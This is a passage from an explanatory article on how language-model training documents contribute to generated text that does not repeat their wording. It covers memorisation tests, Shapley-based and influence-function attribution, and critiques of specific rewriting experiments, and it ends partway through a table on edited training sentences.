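# How training documents contribute to generated text that does not repeat their wording

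## What it means for a training document to contribute to a text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of web pages, books, news articles and computer code. Sometimes a model reproduces a passage from its training documents word for word. Much of its other output matches no document for more than a few words at a time. That output also results from training, and it may depend on documents that make the same statement in other words or that only deal with the same subject. The extent of this dependence matters to authors and publishers, partly because copyright law protects wording rather than ideas, and to anyone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer. Researchers have measured it in several ways, from a 2024 test that scored a training document against rewritten versions of itself to experiments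 that retrain whole models with some of the text left out.

### How a model learns from a document

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. After "So long and thanks for", for example, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To generate text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. In practice the units are *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words, each identified by its own number.

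Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, consists of this prediction task on existing text, where the right answer is the token that comes next. The *loss* measures how bad the prediction was. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats. The loss of a longer text is usually the average over its tokens. If "all" is followed by "the", to which the model gives a probability of 0.77, the loss for "the" is 0.26 nats and the average for the two words is 0.54 nats. The model will produce this pair about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77).

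After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The *gradient* of a text is the direction in which training on that text would push the parameters to lower its loss. One push might raise the probability of "that" only slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10, lowering the loss on the word from 2.53 to 2.30 nats.

A training document can contribute to later output only by shifting the model's parameters, and those same parameters produce the probabilities for every other text. The document can therefore affect text that does not repeat its wording. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes how models complete the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book with "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The models produced the same continuation when the researchers replaced the Dursleys with "Mr and Mrs Weasley, residing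 at four Privet Drive". Even a phrase learned word for word depended on something more abstract than the exact words before it.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a much smaller, selected dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. The common supervised form uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text in about 3.1 billion documents, compared with 1.6 billion tokens in the final stages that turn the model into an assistant. One document among a few thousand fine-tuning examples can affect the model far more than one web page among three billion, so a result from fine-tuning does not necessarily hold for pretraining.

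### Degrees of rewording

Experiments on this subject vary in how much the training document differs from the text under study. To illustrate the range, suppose a model writes, "The morning ferry leaves Port Ellery at 9:15 and reaches Skarn Island forty minutes later." Here are five documents that might have been in its training data, each with the number of words it shares with that sentence.

| Relation to the model's sentence | Training document | Longest shared run of words | Shared words (of 15) |
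|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The morning ferry leaves Port Ellery at 9:15 and reaches Skarn Island forty minutes later. | 15 | 15 |
| Near-duplicate | The early ferry leaves Port Ellery at 9:15 and arrives at Skarn Island forty minutes later. | 7 | 13 |
| Paraphrase | At a quarter past nine each morning a boat sets out from Port Ellery, docking at Skarn Island two-thirds of an hour afterwards. | 2 | 6 |
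| Semantic duplicate | What time does a traveller on the quarter-past-nine boat from Port Ellery step ashore on Skarn Island? 9:55. | 2 | 5 |
| Same-topic text | Storms closed the harbour on Skarn Island for most of that winter, and the ferry company laid off half its crew. | 2 | 5 |

A near-duplicate differs from the other text by a few replaced, inserted or moved words. A paraphrase states the same content in different wording. A semantic duplicate poses or answers the same problem, however differently. In this example, the problem is to find the arrival time, which the reader must work out from the ferry sentence. A same-topic text shares the subject but neither the statements nor the wording. The counts drop steeply after the near-duplicate and then change little, so counting words identifies copies well enough but barely distinguishes a paraphrase of the timetable from a remark about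 the weather on the same island.

Researchers draw the boundaries in different places, and their terms do not always correspond. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count a near-duplicate as the same text for their purposes if it falls within a tolerance set by the experimenter. *FictionalQA* (2025) has a separate term, factual memorisation, for output with the same meaning and factual content as a training passage but completely different surface text. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish a valid paraphrase, which keeps the conditions under which a statement is true, from entailment, where the output follows from the source. By that standard, the ferry sentence follows from the 9:55 item but does not paraphrase it.

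### Similarity, effect and membership

Someone who calls a text "copied from" or "based on" a document may mean that the text resembles the document (similarity), that the model would have written something else if it had not been trained on the document (leave-one-out effect), or only that the document was in the training data (membership). These meanings give different answers more often than one might expect.

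The leave-one-out effect of a document is the difference between a model trained on all the data and a model trained in the same way on the same data minus that document. The difference can be measured in loss. If a text has a loss of 1.30 nats per token under the model trained without the document and 1.25 under the model trained with it, the document's effect on that text is 0.05 nats per token. The models can also be compared by what they write. Worledge and colleagues use the example of the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" and the answer "3,475 kilometers". If the model trained without a certain source answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed to the content of the answer. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute to the content, although the loss on the original wording may well have changed.

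The definition is clear but hard to apply. Two training runs on identical data differ somewhat by chance, a problem that *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) raises for any method that takes retraining results as its target. Pretraining a large model even once is also expensive. Redundancy is a further problem, and it matters a great deal for reworded text. If fifty web pages give the ferry times, leaving out any one of them will change almost nothing, even though the model's answer depends on the fifty together. A small leave-one-out effect can therefore mean either that a document was irrelevant or that other documents contained the same information.

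A document can be in the training data and match the output exactly without having contributed to it. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a case from Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters. Given a prompt with medical abbreviations, the model wrote out their full names in a sequence that occurs only once in its pretraining data. A version of the model saved before it had trained on that sequence already produced it. Huang, Yang and Potts sorted rare sequences of this kind by hand in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the paper behind the post. Templates, where the prompt usually supplies the variable part, made up 54%. Another 21% had slightly different variants, 17% continued a pattern such as an ordered list of numbers, and 8% combined frequent phrases.

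Output can also match a text that the training data did not contain. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete from the first. They then deleted those sequences from the data and pretrained new models from scratch. When the filter removed only exact copies, the new models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When it removed any passage sharing five consecutive tokens with them, the models completed about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. For every still-completed sequence that the researchers looked up in the original data, they found near-duplicates that had escaped the filter. Whether those sequences were "in the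 training data" therefore depends on how much rewording one tolerates. For longer texts, it also depends on whether one means the whole work or passages in it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a novel that appeared after the training cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1. The training data did not include the novel but very probably included the lines it repeatedly quotes from Poe's "The Raven".

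Conversely, a document can affect the output without closely resembling it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on several thousand facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They retrieved ten sentences per fact by each of several methods, gave the finished model one extra training step on each sentence, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences found by a word-based search raised it by 0.41% on average, and sentences listed in the dataset as stating the fact raised it by 0.52%. Sentences chosen by comparing gradients raised it by 0.90%, though far fewer of them stated the fact. When the researchers used gradients to search the full pretraining data, some of the top results shared little more than a name with the fact. For the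 correct prediction that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top-ranked passage was a biography of a California professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. These results make it hard to assume that the passage stating a fact contributed most to the model's learning it, but they are only indirect evidence about leave-one-out effects, because adding a training step at the end differs from leaving a document out from the start.

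The only impossible combination is for a document to have a leave-one-out effect without having been in the training data, though a rewritten copy of it that was in the data can have one.

### Why word-for-word copying became the usual test

*Verbatim memorisation* is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training data word for word. The usual test splits a passage into two parts, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the first and checks whether it continues with the second. In the simplest version, the model always outputs the most probable next token, so the result is either yes or no.

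Testing for matching text needs no retraining, and a computer can do it without judging meaning. A long match is also hard to explain as coincidence. Even if a model gave each correct token a probability of 0.9, sampling would produce fifty correct tokens in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Copied passages are also good evidence in privacy and copyright disputes. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it filed a 127-page exhibit of its own articles as reproduced by GPT-4.

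In the terms above, the test establishes similarity and membership, but the effect must be inferred. Cooper and colleagues checked how safe that inference is, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after its training cutoff. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copying could be due to ordinary predictability. A long match is strong evidence of an effect. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single later passage behind the second figure turned out to have been in the training data.

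The absence of a match is weak evidence that a document did not contribute. After setting aside quotations of older text, the same researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it gave any passage in a later novel by the same author. Only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Most of the exact wording the model had retained would never appear in ordinary use, and this test would not detect a retelling of the plot in new words.

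### Tools for measuring resemblance

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and two texts have *n-gram overlap* when they share such runs. Developers use this overlap to check whether test questions have leaked into training data; for Llama 3, they looked for shared runs of 8 tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues can search 4.6 trillion training tokens for the longest exact matches to a model's answer within about 4.5 seconds, but they warn against reading a match as a cause of the answer. Changing a word breaks every run that contains it. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in code split the longer matches into short fragments that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

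*BM25*, a standard score in search engines, rates a document by the words it shares with a query, regardless of their order. A shared word adds more to the score if it is rare in the collection or occurs often in the document, and the score is adjusted for document length. The weight for rarity grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size divided by the number of documents that contain the word. In a million documents, "Skarn" might occur in ten and get a weight of about 11.5, while "the" might occur in 900,000 and get about 0.1. BM25 would find the paraphrase of the ferry sentence through its place names, and the storm report partly for the same reason.

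*Embedding similarity* is meant to compare texts by meaning rather than wording. A separate model, trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, turns each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. "9:15" and "a quarter past nine" can be close despite having no word in common. But texts on the same subject also tend to be close, and no fixed value separates texts that make the same statement from texts that only share a topic.

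None of these tools uses the model that wrote the text, so they measure only similarity. Researchers still use them in *training data attribution*, the scoring of training documents by their contribution to a given output, because they need little compute. The evidence that they are good substitutes for other attribution methods is mixed. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve scoring methods on fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tested how well one method's scores predict which of two training documents another method will rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same family, such as two that both use gradients. Across families, only word overlap paired with embeddings exceeded 65%. BM25 disagreed with the other methods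 where training examples shared a structure but differed in wording, as reworded documents do. The study compared the scores with one another and not with retrained models, so it does not show which family comes closest to the true leave-one-out effect.

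## Scoring a document against rewritten versions of itself

If a model's output can depend on a document without repeating its words, a good attribution method should still identify the document as a source when given a rewritten version of it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* by asking GPT-4 to rewrite passages from a model's training data in versions increasingly different from the original. For each version, they recorded how high the original ranked as a source among about 320,000 pieces of training text. They concluded that a training document contributes significantly even to a complete rewrite that keeps only its topic. Whether the results support this conclusion depends on how the score works and on what GPT-4 wrote.

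### Dividing credit among documents

The score comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint profit fairly among the members of a group when the amount each one adds depends on who else is there. If the members join one at a time, a member's *Shapley value* is the rise in profit when that member joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. For training data, the members are documents, and the profit is the benefit of training on them, such as the fall in a model's loss on some target text.

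Write U(S) for the benefit of training on a set of documents S. The Shapley value of document z among N documents is

φ(z) = (1/N) × [A(0) + A(1) + … + A(N − 1)],

where A(k) is the average of U(S with z added) − U(S) over all sets S of k other documents.

In this invented example, the target is again the ferry sentence. Documents A and B both give the ferry times in other words, and document C is the report about winter storms. Suppose that training on A or B alone lowers the loss on the target by 0.30 nats, and that training on both lowers it no further. Adding C always lowers it by another 0.06. A comes before B in half of the possible orders and adds 0.30 in those. It adds nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 0.15. B also gets 0.15 and C gets 0.06, and the three values add up to the total reduction of 0.36. The leave-one-out effects are zero for A and B and 0.06 for C, which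 would rank the storm report above both documents that give the ferry times.

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: a document that never changes anything gets zero, two documents with the same effect get the same amount, the amounts add up to the total benefit, and the values for several target texts can be added together. These conditions make it a reasonable way to share credit, but they do not ensure that it predicts the effect of deleting a document. In the example, A has a positive value, yet deleting it would change nothing. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) proves more generally that, without assumptions about how the benefits of different documents combine, no test based on Shapley values can identify the more useful of two datasets better than guessing would.

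Computing the value exactly means training a model on every subset of the data, and 300 documents have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sampling subsets helps, but it still takes many training runs, and chance differences between the runs add noise. The result also describes the average behaviour of a training procedure, while people usually want to know about one particular model.

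### Scoring during a single training run

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by dividing up the credit at every step of one run and adding up the results. They call this *In-Run Data Shapley*. In the derivation below, gradients point towards lower loss, as before. (The paper uses the usual mathematical convention with the opposite sign, and it tracks the change in loss rather than the fall. This makes no difference to the argument.)

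At step t the model has parameters w, and the training program takes a small batch of documents. It adds up their gradients, multiplies the sum by the learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, and moves the parameters by the result. If the program had used only a subset S of the batch, the loss L on the target text would have fallen by

U(S) = L(w) − L(w + η × sum of the gradients g(z) for z in S).

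This is the benefit to divide. Since the learning rate is small, the parameters barely move, and over such a short distance the loss changes almost in a straight line. The fall is then approximately the dot product of the target's gradient, g\*, with the movement of the parameters:

U(S) ≈ η × sum of g\* · g(z) for z in S.

A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. It is positive if the two texts push the parameters in broadly the same direction, negative if they push in opposite directions, and close to zero if the texts are largely unrelated. In this approximation, a document adds the same amount whichever other documents are present, so averaging over orders of arrival changes nothing, and the document's Shapley value for the step is η g\* · g(z). Its total score is the sum of these values over all the steps in which it appeared.

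This *first-order* score is identical to an idealised version of TracIn, a 2020 method that researchers had thought required too much computation to be practical. The main advance of the 2024 paper was a way to compute it quickly. In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one position in a text is the product of two much shorter vectors, the input and the error signal that comes back from later layers. The dot product of two such gradients equals the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals, so the program never has to construct the full gradients. It adds the target text to each batch and obtains the scores with little extra computation. In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on one graphics processor at 76.2 texts per second without scoring, 70.5 with this method, and 4.2 with a direct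 implementation of the scoring.

The straight-line approximation ignores overlap between documents. The *second-order* score corrects for this with the curvature of the target's loss, a matrix H that describes how g\* changes as the parameters move:

φ(z) ≈ η g\* · g(z) − (η²/2) × g(z) · H · (sum of the gradients in the batch).

The deduction grows if the rest of the batch pushes in the same direction as z. In another invented example, a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1, the target's gradient is (2, 1), and H multiplies everything by 5. Documents A and B are reworded versions of each other and happen to have the same gradient, (2, 0). Document C has the gradient (0, 1).

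| Document | First-order score | Second-order score, batch of A and C | Second-order score, batch of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | not in batch | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Document A alone would lower the loss by 0.30, and adding B would lower it by only another 0.10. The second-order score averages the two amounts and gives A and B 0.20 each. C overlaps with neither, so its score stays the same.

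In real training this correction is very small. It scales with the square of the learning rate, which was at most 0.0006 in the main experiment, and it shares credit only among the 16 texts in the same batch. The order of training affects the score. If A and B in the example had been in separate steps, the first would have scored 0.30 and the second 0.10, with no averaging. Wang and colleagues also observed that scores shrink towards zero during training, so a text tends to score lower if the model trains on it later.

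They checked the approximations at step 3,500 of a GPT-2 run by estimating the Shapley values of a batch from 1,000 random orderings of its documents. The first-order scores had a typical error of about 0.0003, and adding the second-order term did not notably improve accuracy. This confirms that the method computes the intended quantity, but that quantity differs from a leave-one-out effect. At every step, the calculation starts from the parameters that the full training run reached, so it counts a document's immediate effect on the loss but not its effect on what the model learned from later text.

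### Three passages and four kinds of rewriting

For the rewriting test, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on a version of the Pile, a public pretraining dataset, with the copyrighted content removed. They cut the text into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and ranked each chunk as one document. They report training for 500,000 steps with 16 chunks per step, which would cover 8 million chunks. However, the ranking covers only about 320,000 chunks, which would take 20,000 steps. Another run in the same paper lasted exactly 20,000 steps, so the ranks may come from a model fairly early in training.

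The results are averages over only three source passages: a Wikipedia paragraph about new members of the band OAG, a CNN paragraph about reactions to Barack Obama's election, and a princeton.edu paragraph about the Haber–Bosch process for making ammonia. Each paragraph is about 60 to 120 words long, so the chunks in the ranking probably also contained other text. Wang and colleagues print their complete exchanges with GPT-4, which show what the four level names mean in practice.

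- **"Partial exactly the same"** keeps the original paragraph as the answer to a writing task. GPT-4 only invented the task.
- **"Paraphrase"** is GPT-4's response to a plain request to paraphrase the paragraph.
- **"Significant paraphrase"** comes from a further request to "make it less look like the original paragraph".
- **"Similar topic"** is a new writing task with a new answer, on "a less similar but not completely irrelevant topic".

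For each of these texts, the researchers ranked all the chunks by four scores: the two in-run scores, BM25, and an influence function, which estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. They computed the influence function on only the model's last linear layers. The table gives the average rank of the original, with that rank as a percentage of 320,000 in brackets.

| Text to explain | In-run score, first order | In-run score, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
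|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exactly the same | 1 (top 0.0003%) | 1 (top 0.0003%) | 1 (top 0.0003%) | 1 (top 0.0003%) |
| Paraphrase | 1 (top 0.0003%) | 1 (top 0.0003%) | 1 (top 0.0003%) | 1 (top 0.0003%) |
| Significant paraphrase | 32.3 (top 0.010%) | 32 (top 0.010%) | 39.3 (top 0.012%) | 1.6 (top 0.0005%) |
| Similar topic | 145.6 (top 0.046%) | 141.6 (top 0.044%) | 292 (top 0.091%) | 20,917.3 (top 6.5%) |

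A score unrelated to the text would rank the original around 160,000th on average. In the last row, the first-order score's average rank was about 1,100 times better than that, and BM25's was about 8 times better. Three passages is a very small sample, but luck cannot explain the first-order score's result. Its average of 145.6 means that the three ranks add up to about 437, and since no rank can be lower than 1, even the worst-placed original was within the top 435. Three random draws would produce a total that low less than once in a billion attempts. The BM25 average is less informative because its three ranks add up to about 62,750, and a single passage could account for nearly all of that.

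### Does a complete rewrite still draw on its source?

Wang and colleagues base their conclusion on the last row, where they describe the text as a complete rewrite. They say the Wikipedia passage about OAG can contribute significantly to a story about a musician even though the two share no words. They argue that some data owners should receive royalties in such cases. The published version keeps both the table and this argument.

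The story is about Elena, a classical violinist who tries playing with a jazz band. It contains no fact from the OAG passage, which lists the members of a real band and their recordings. At most, the two texts share the theme of combining musical traditions. The other two "similar topic" texts are no closer in content. For the passage on the Haber–Bosch process, GPT-4 wrote about Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, and for the passage on Obama's election it wrote about the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. None of the three texts paraphrases its passage, and the one on Salk is hardly even on the same topic.

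Only the "significant paraphrase" row contains rewrites, and they are much closer to the originals than the name suggests. The version of the OAG passage keeps the names of all the musicians and songs, as well as "aslinatif", the band's invented word for its style. The version of the CNN passage opens with the same words, "The morning after Obama's", and repeats a New York Times headline in full. BM25, which matches only words, gave the originals an average rank of 1.6 and clearly beat both in-run scores. At this level, the test therefore cannot separate the effect of meaning on the in-run scores from the effect of shared names and phrases.

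Only the last row separates the in-run score from BM25. There the in-run score picks up something that BM25 misses, but it is hard to tell what. The text about the Supreme Court follows the CNN paragraph almost sentence by sentence. In both, newspapers announce the event the morning after, supporters weep, and even opponents acknowledge its importance. A model that learned this pattern from the CNN paragraph would assign the new text a higher probability without having learned anything about elections. Similarly, the text on Salk and the passage on Haber and Bosch both describe scientists overcoming technical obstacles. Genre, tone and sentence structure could all contribute to the ranks, along with topic.

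Random chance is also an easy standard to beat. The Pile contains computer code, court opinions, mathematical exercises and even blank space, and almost any well-written English article should prepare a model better than these for a story about a violinist. A stricter test would compare the OAG passage with other articles about musicians, or at least with the other two source passages. If the Haber–Bosch passage also ranked in the top few hundred for the violin story, the OAG passage's high rank would be weak evidence that its musical subject mattered. The published table has no comparison of this kind.

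The word "significantly" is also a problem, because a rank does not measure a share of credit. The average share among 320,000 chunks is about 0.0003%, so a chunk with a hundred times the average score could rank very high and still receive only 0.03% of the credit. Wang and colleagues plot the distribution of scores, and most are close to zero while a few are much higher, but the plot does not show where the three originals fall. In-run scores add up to the total fall in loss, so dividing the original's score by that total would give its share, but the paper reports only ranks. By those ranks, an average of about 145 other chunks scored higher than the original for the "similar topic" texts.

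The evidence that the scores are meaningful is better for large groups of documents. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues scored training chunks against general validation text from the Pile and found that about 16% had negative scores. They removed these chunks and trained a new model, which reached a given loss in about 25% fewer steps. This retraining tested the effect of removing about a sixth of the data, much of it junk. They did not retrain the model without the OAG passage to see whether its loss on the violin story went up.

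### Text that the model did not write

In the first row of the 2024 test, the target is mostly the original paragraph, and in the other three it is a text by GPT-4. The score measures how training chunks lowered GPT-2's loss on these texts, so the result is about predicting text that GPT-2 did not write. With 124 million parameters, GPT-2 would be very unlikely to produce anything as coherent as the violin story. The same score could in principle apply to the model's own output, but *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that In-Run Data Shapley needs the target text before training starts, and a model's answers exist only afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training and using them later to compute approximate scores. In the published version they add that it is unclear which copies to choose.

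An experiment on a different model suggests that the distinction matters. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) used an OLMo model with 1.2 billion parameters and 988 prompt-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each pair. The researchers then took five training examples that shared many words with the paraphrase, always including the original, and checked which had the gradient most similar to the paraphrase's. The original did in 99.3% of cases. Next they gave the model the paraphrased prompts and let it write its own answers. With these answers as targets, the original came first in only 21.8% of cases, when guessing would give 20%. Using only certain parts of the model raised this to about 26% at best.

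This does not show that the original examples contributed nothing to the model's answers. The model may have answered a prompt quite differently from the training example and drawn on other data, in which case the original was the wrong document to look for. It may also have drawn on the original in a way that can no longer be detected from the finished model's gradients. Hinterleitner and colleagues also did not add up scores during training, so they did not directly test In-Run Data Shapley. But the result does mean that a gradient-based method's success with paraphrases from another model is poor evidence that it will find the sources of a model's own text.

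### Repeating the test with a different optimiser

The derivation of the in-run score assumes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where every parameter moves in proportion to its gradient, but Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the usual type of optimiser for language models. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and divides each parameter's movement by the typical size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small but steady gradients move much further than under SGD. They treat SGD as a workable approximation and leave a version for Adam to future research.

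In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a version of the score for Adam and repeated the rewriting test. The new score replaces the training document's gradient in the dot product with an approximation of the update that Adam would make. Within a single Adam run, its correlation with the measured effects of individual training examples on the loss after one step was 0.999, compared with 0.84 for the SGD-based score. The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.11, but that compares scores across separate runs with the two optimisers. The 0.84 correlation is more relevant to the 2024 experiment, which applied the SGD formula to gradients from an AdamW run.

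Ding and colleagues ran a much smaller rewriting test, using DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, and about 350,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They ranked each original among roughly 1,000 training texts, so chance would give a rank of about 500. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rewritten versions, each a single sentence. Ding and colleagues were stricter about wording than the 2024 study. For the last two levels, they banned names and long content words from the original and discarded any sentence that still shared too many words with it.

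| Text to explain | In-run score for SGD | In-run score for Adam | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial exactly the same | 166.4 | 3.4 | 140.8 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 150.0 | 6.6 | 151.8 | 1.4 |
| Significant paraphrase | 192.6 | 96.6 | 152.6 | 169.8 |
| Similar topic | 233.0 | 69.4 | 150.4 | 328.4 |

The SGD-based score, the type Wang and colleagues used, did badly here. Even for a lightly edited copy, it placed the original at rank 166, whereas the 2024 study ranked it first. The influence function gave the original nearly the same rank at every level, as if its score depended on the original itself and hardly at all on the text being explained. Differences in model, data and text length could all play a part, and the results do not prove that the 2024 ranks were wrong, but they show that the SGD-based score's success does not automatically carry over to a new setting.

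The Adam-based score supports the general idea better. With the banned words gone, BM25 could no longer reliably find the originals at the "significant paraphrase" level. The Adam-based score did better, ranking them at 96.6 compared with 169.8 for BM25. The 2024 test could not make this comparison. But a rank of 96.6 out of 1,000 is only within the top 10%, far from the top 0.01% in the earlier study. It is also strange that the originals ranked higher for "similar topic" texts than for heavy paraphrases.

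The paper's example may explain why. In the original sentence, supporters of Joseph Brooks briefly seize an arsenal during the Brooks–Baxter War of 1874. In the "similar topic" version, opposing forces temporarily take over a military installation in a historical dispute. This is the same event with the details removed, so it is closer to a paraphrase than to a new text on the same subject. In the 2024 study, "similar topic" meant a story about a different person in a different situation. The two tests use the same four names for different degrees of rewording, so rows with the same name in the two tables are not equivalent.

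### Why the score may miss real sources

A document that did contribute can also be ranked low. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a test for which the correct answers are known. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on documents that stated invented facts in varied wording, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents that stated it. They then asked the model about the facts in a format that did not occur in the training data and checked whether attribution methods could recover those documents.

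Simple gradient dot products and TracIn, which are close relatives of the first-order in-run score, mostly failed. In the task with invented functions, which always return the same value, they found less than 35% of the right documents, however many documents stated each fact. TRAK, a more elaborate gradient method, found about 90% when one document stated each fact but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. BM25 did well throughout because the documents and questions shared distinctive names. When *DATE-LM* (2025) removed much of this kind of overlap by consistently corrupting the labels of the facts, attribution methods beat BM25.

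The loss causes part of the problem. Each token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Once a model has learned a fact and predicts the crucial word with a probability of 0.95, that word's gradient shrinks to 5% of what it would be without the factor. Words in the document that have nothing to do with the fact then dominate the score. An in-run score should be less affected, because it also counts early steps, before the model had learned the fact. But TracIn also uses gradients from several points in training, and it still failed.

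The researchers replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks the factor 1 − p, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the hardest settings, with 50 documents per fact and many decoys that imitated the questions, gradient dot products had found 1% of the right documents. The new loss alone raised this to 35%, the restriction to ten tokens alone to 30%, and both together to 100%. The model's gradients had therefore contained a clear trace of the sources, which the standard score had averaged out.

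## Influence scores for reworded and reordered sentences

An *influence function* also compares gradients, but it first corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to apply them to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Besides ranking real training documents, they wrote their own training sentences, changed them piece by piece and computed a score for each version. Their results show which kinds of rewording affect the score.

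### From one document to one output

Suppose that training has brought the average loss on N documents to its lowest point. The documents' pulls on the parameters then cancel out. Now give one document z a little extra weight, ε. This adds a pull of ε × g(z), where g(z) is the document's gradient, pointing towards lower loss as before. As the parameters move, the average loss on all the documents rises and they pull back. For a small movement Δ, the strength of this pull is H × Δ, where the matrix H, called the *Hessian*, describes the curvature of the average training loss. The parameters settle where the two pulls balance:

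H × Δ = ε × g(z), so Δ = ε × H⁻¹ g(z).

Let g\* be the gradient of the output, the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. Adding one more copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, which gives

change in the output's log-probability ≈ (1/N) × g\* · H⁻¹ g(z).

The estimated effect of removing the document has the same size but the opposite sign. The calculation needs only the finished model, whereas In-Run Data Shapley adds up scores during training.

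An invented example with two parameters shows what the Hessian does. The first parameter affects ordinary English phrasing, which every document uses, so its curvature is high, at 10. The second affects only texts about Skarn Island and has a curvature of 0.5. The output's gradient is (2, 1). Document A shares some ordinary phrasing with the output and has the gradient (2, 0), while document B gives the ferry times in other words and has the gradient (0, 1). The dot product with the output's gradient is 4 for A and 1 for B. Dividing each document's gradient by the curvature gives (0.2, 0) and (0, 2), which changes the dot products to 0.4 for A and 2 for B. With 1,000 documents, one more copy of B would raise the output's log-probability by about 0.002.

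### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have 52 billion rows and as many columns. Grosse and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

The method starts from a simplified Hessian that cannot have negative curvature and adds a small constant, known as damping, so that the matrix always has an inverse. It includes only the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the parameters, and assumes that different layers do not interact. Each layer then has its own matrix, but even these are too large. Every gradient within a layer is built from inputs and error signals, so EK-FAC summarises the inputs in one small matrix and the error signals in another, as if the two were statistically independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries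 each replace one with a trillion. The small matrices define a set of directions in which the parameters can move, and EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction separately, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence. Applying the inverse then only requires dividing by these curvatures, as in the example.

This has to happen only once per model. Most of the remaining computation goes into calculating a gradient for every training sequence, so for most experiments the researchers scanned a sample of at least 10 million 512-token sequences. They also tried a faster search that first picks the 10,000 sequences sharing the most distinctive words with the output. They point out that this search misses cases where a model generalises between texts with little wording in common.

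### Which edits preserve the influence

For the editing experiments, Grosse and colleagues invented two facts so that the model could not have already learned them. One is that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and the other is that a substance called gleem consists of hydrogenium and oxium. For the Astrobia fact, the influence score estimates how much a training sentence would raise the probability of "Zorald Pfaff" after "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". The scores followed the same pattern for both facts.

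| Training sentence | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same meaning and the name after the description | Stays high |
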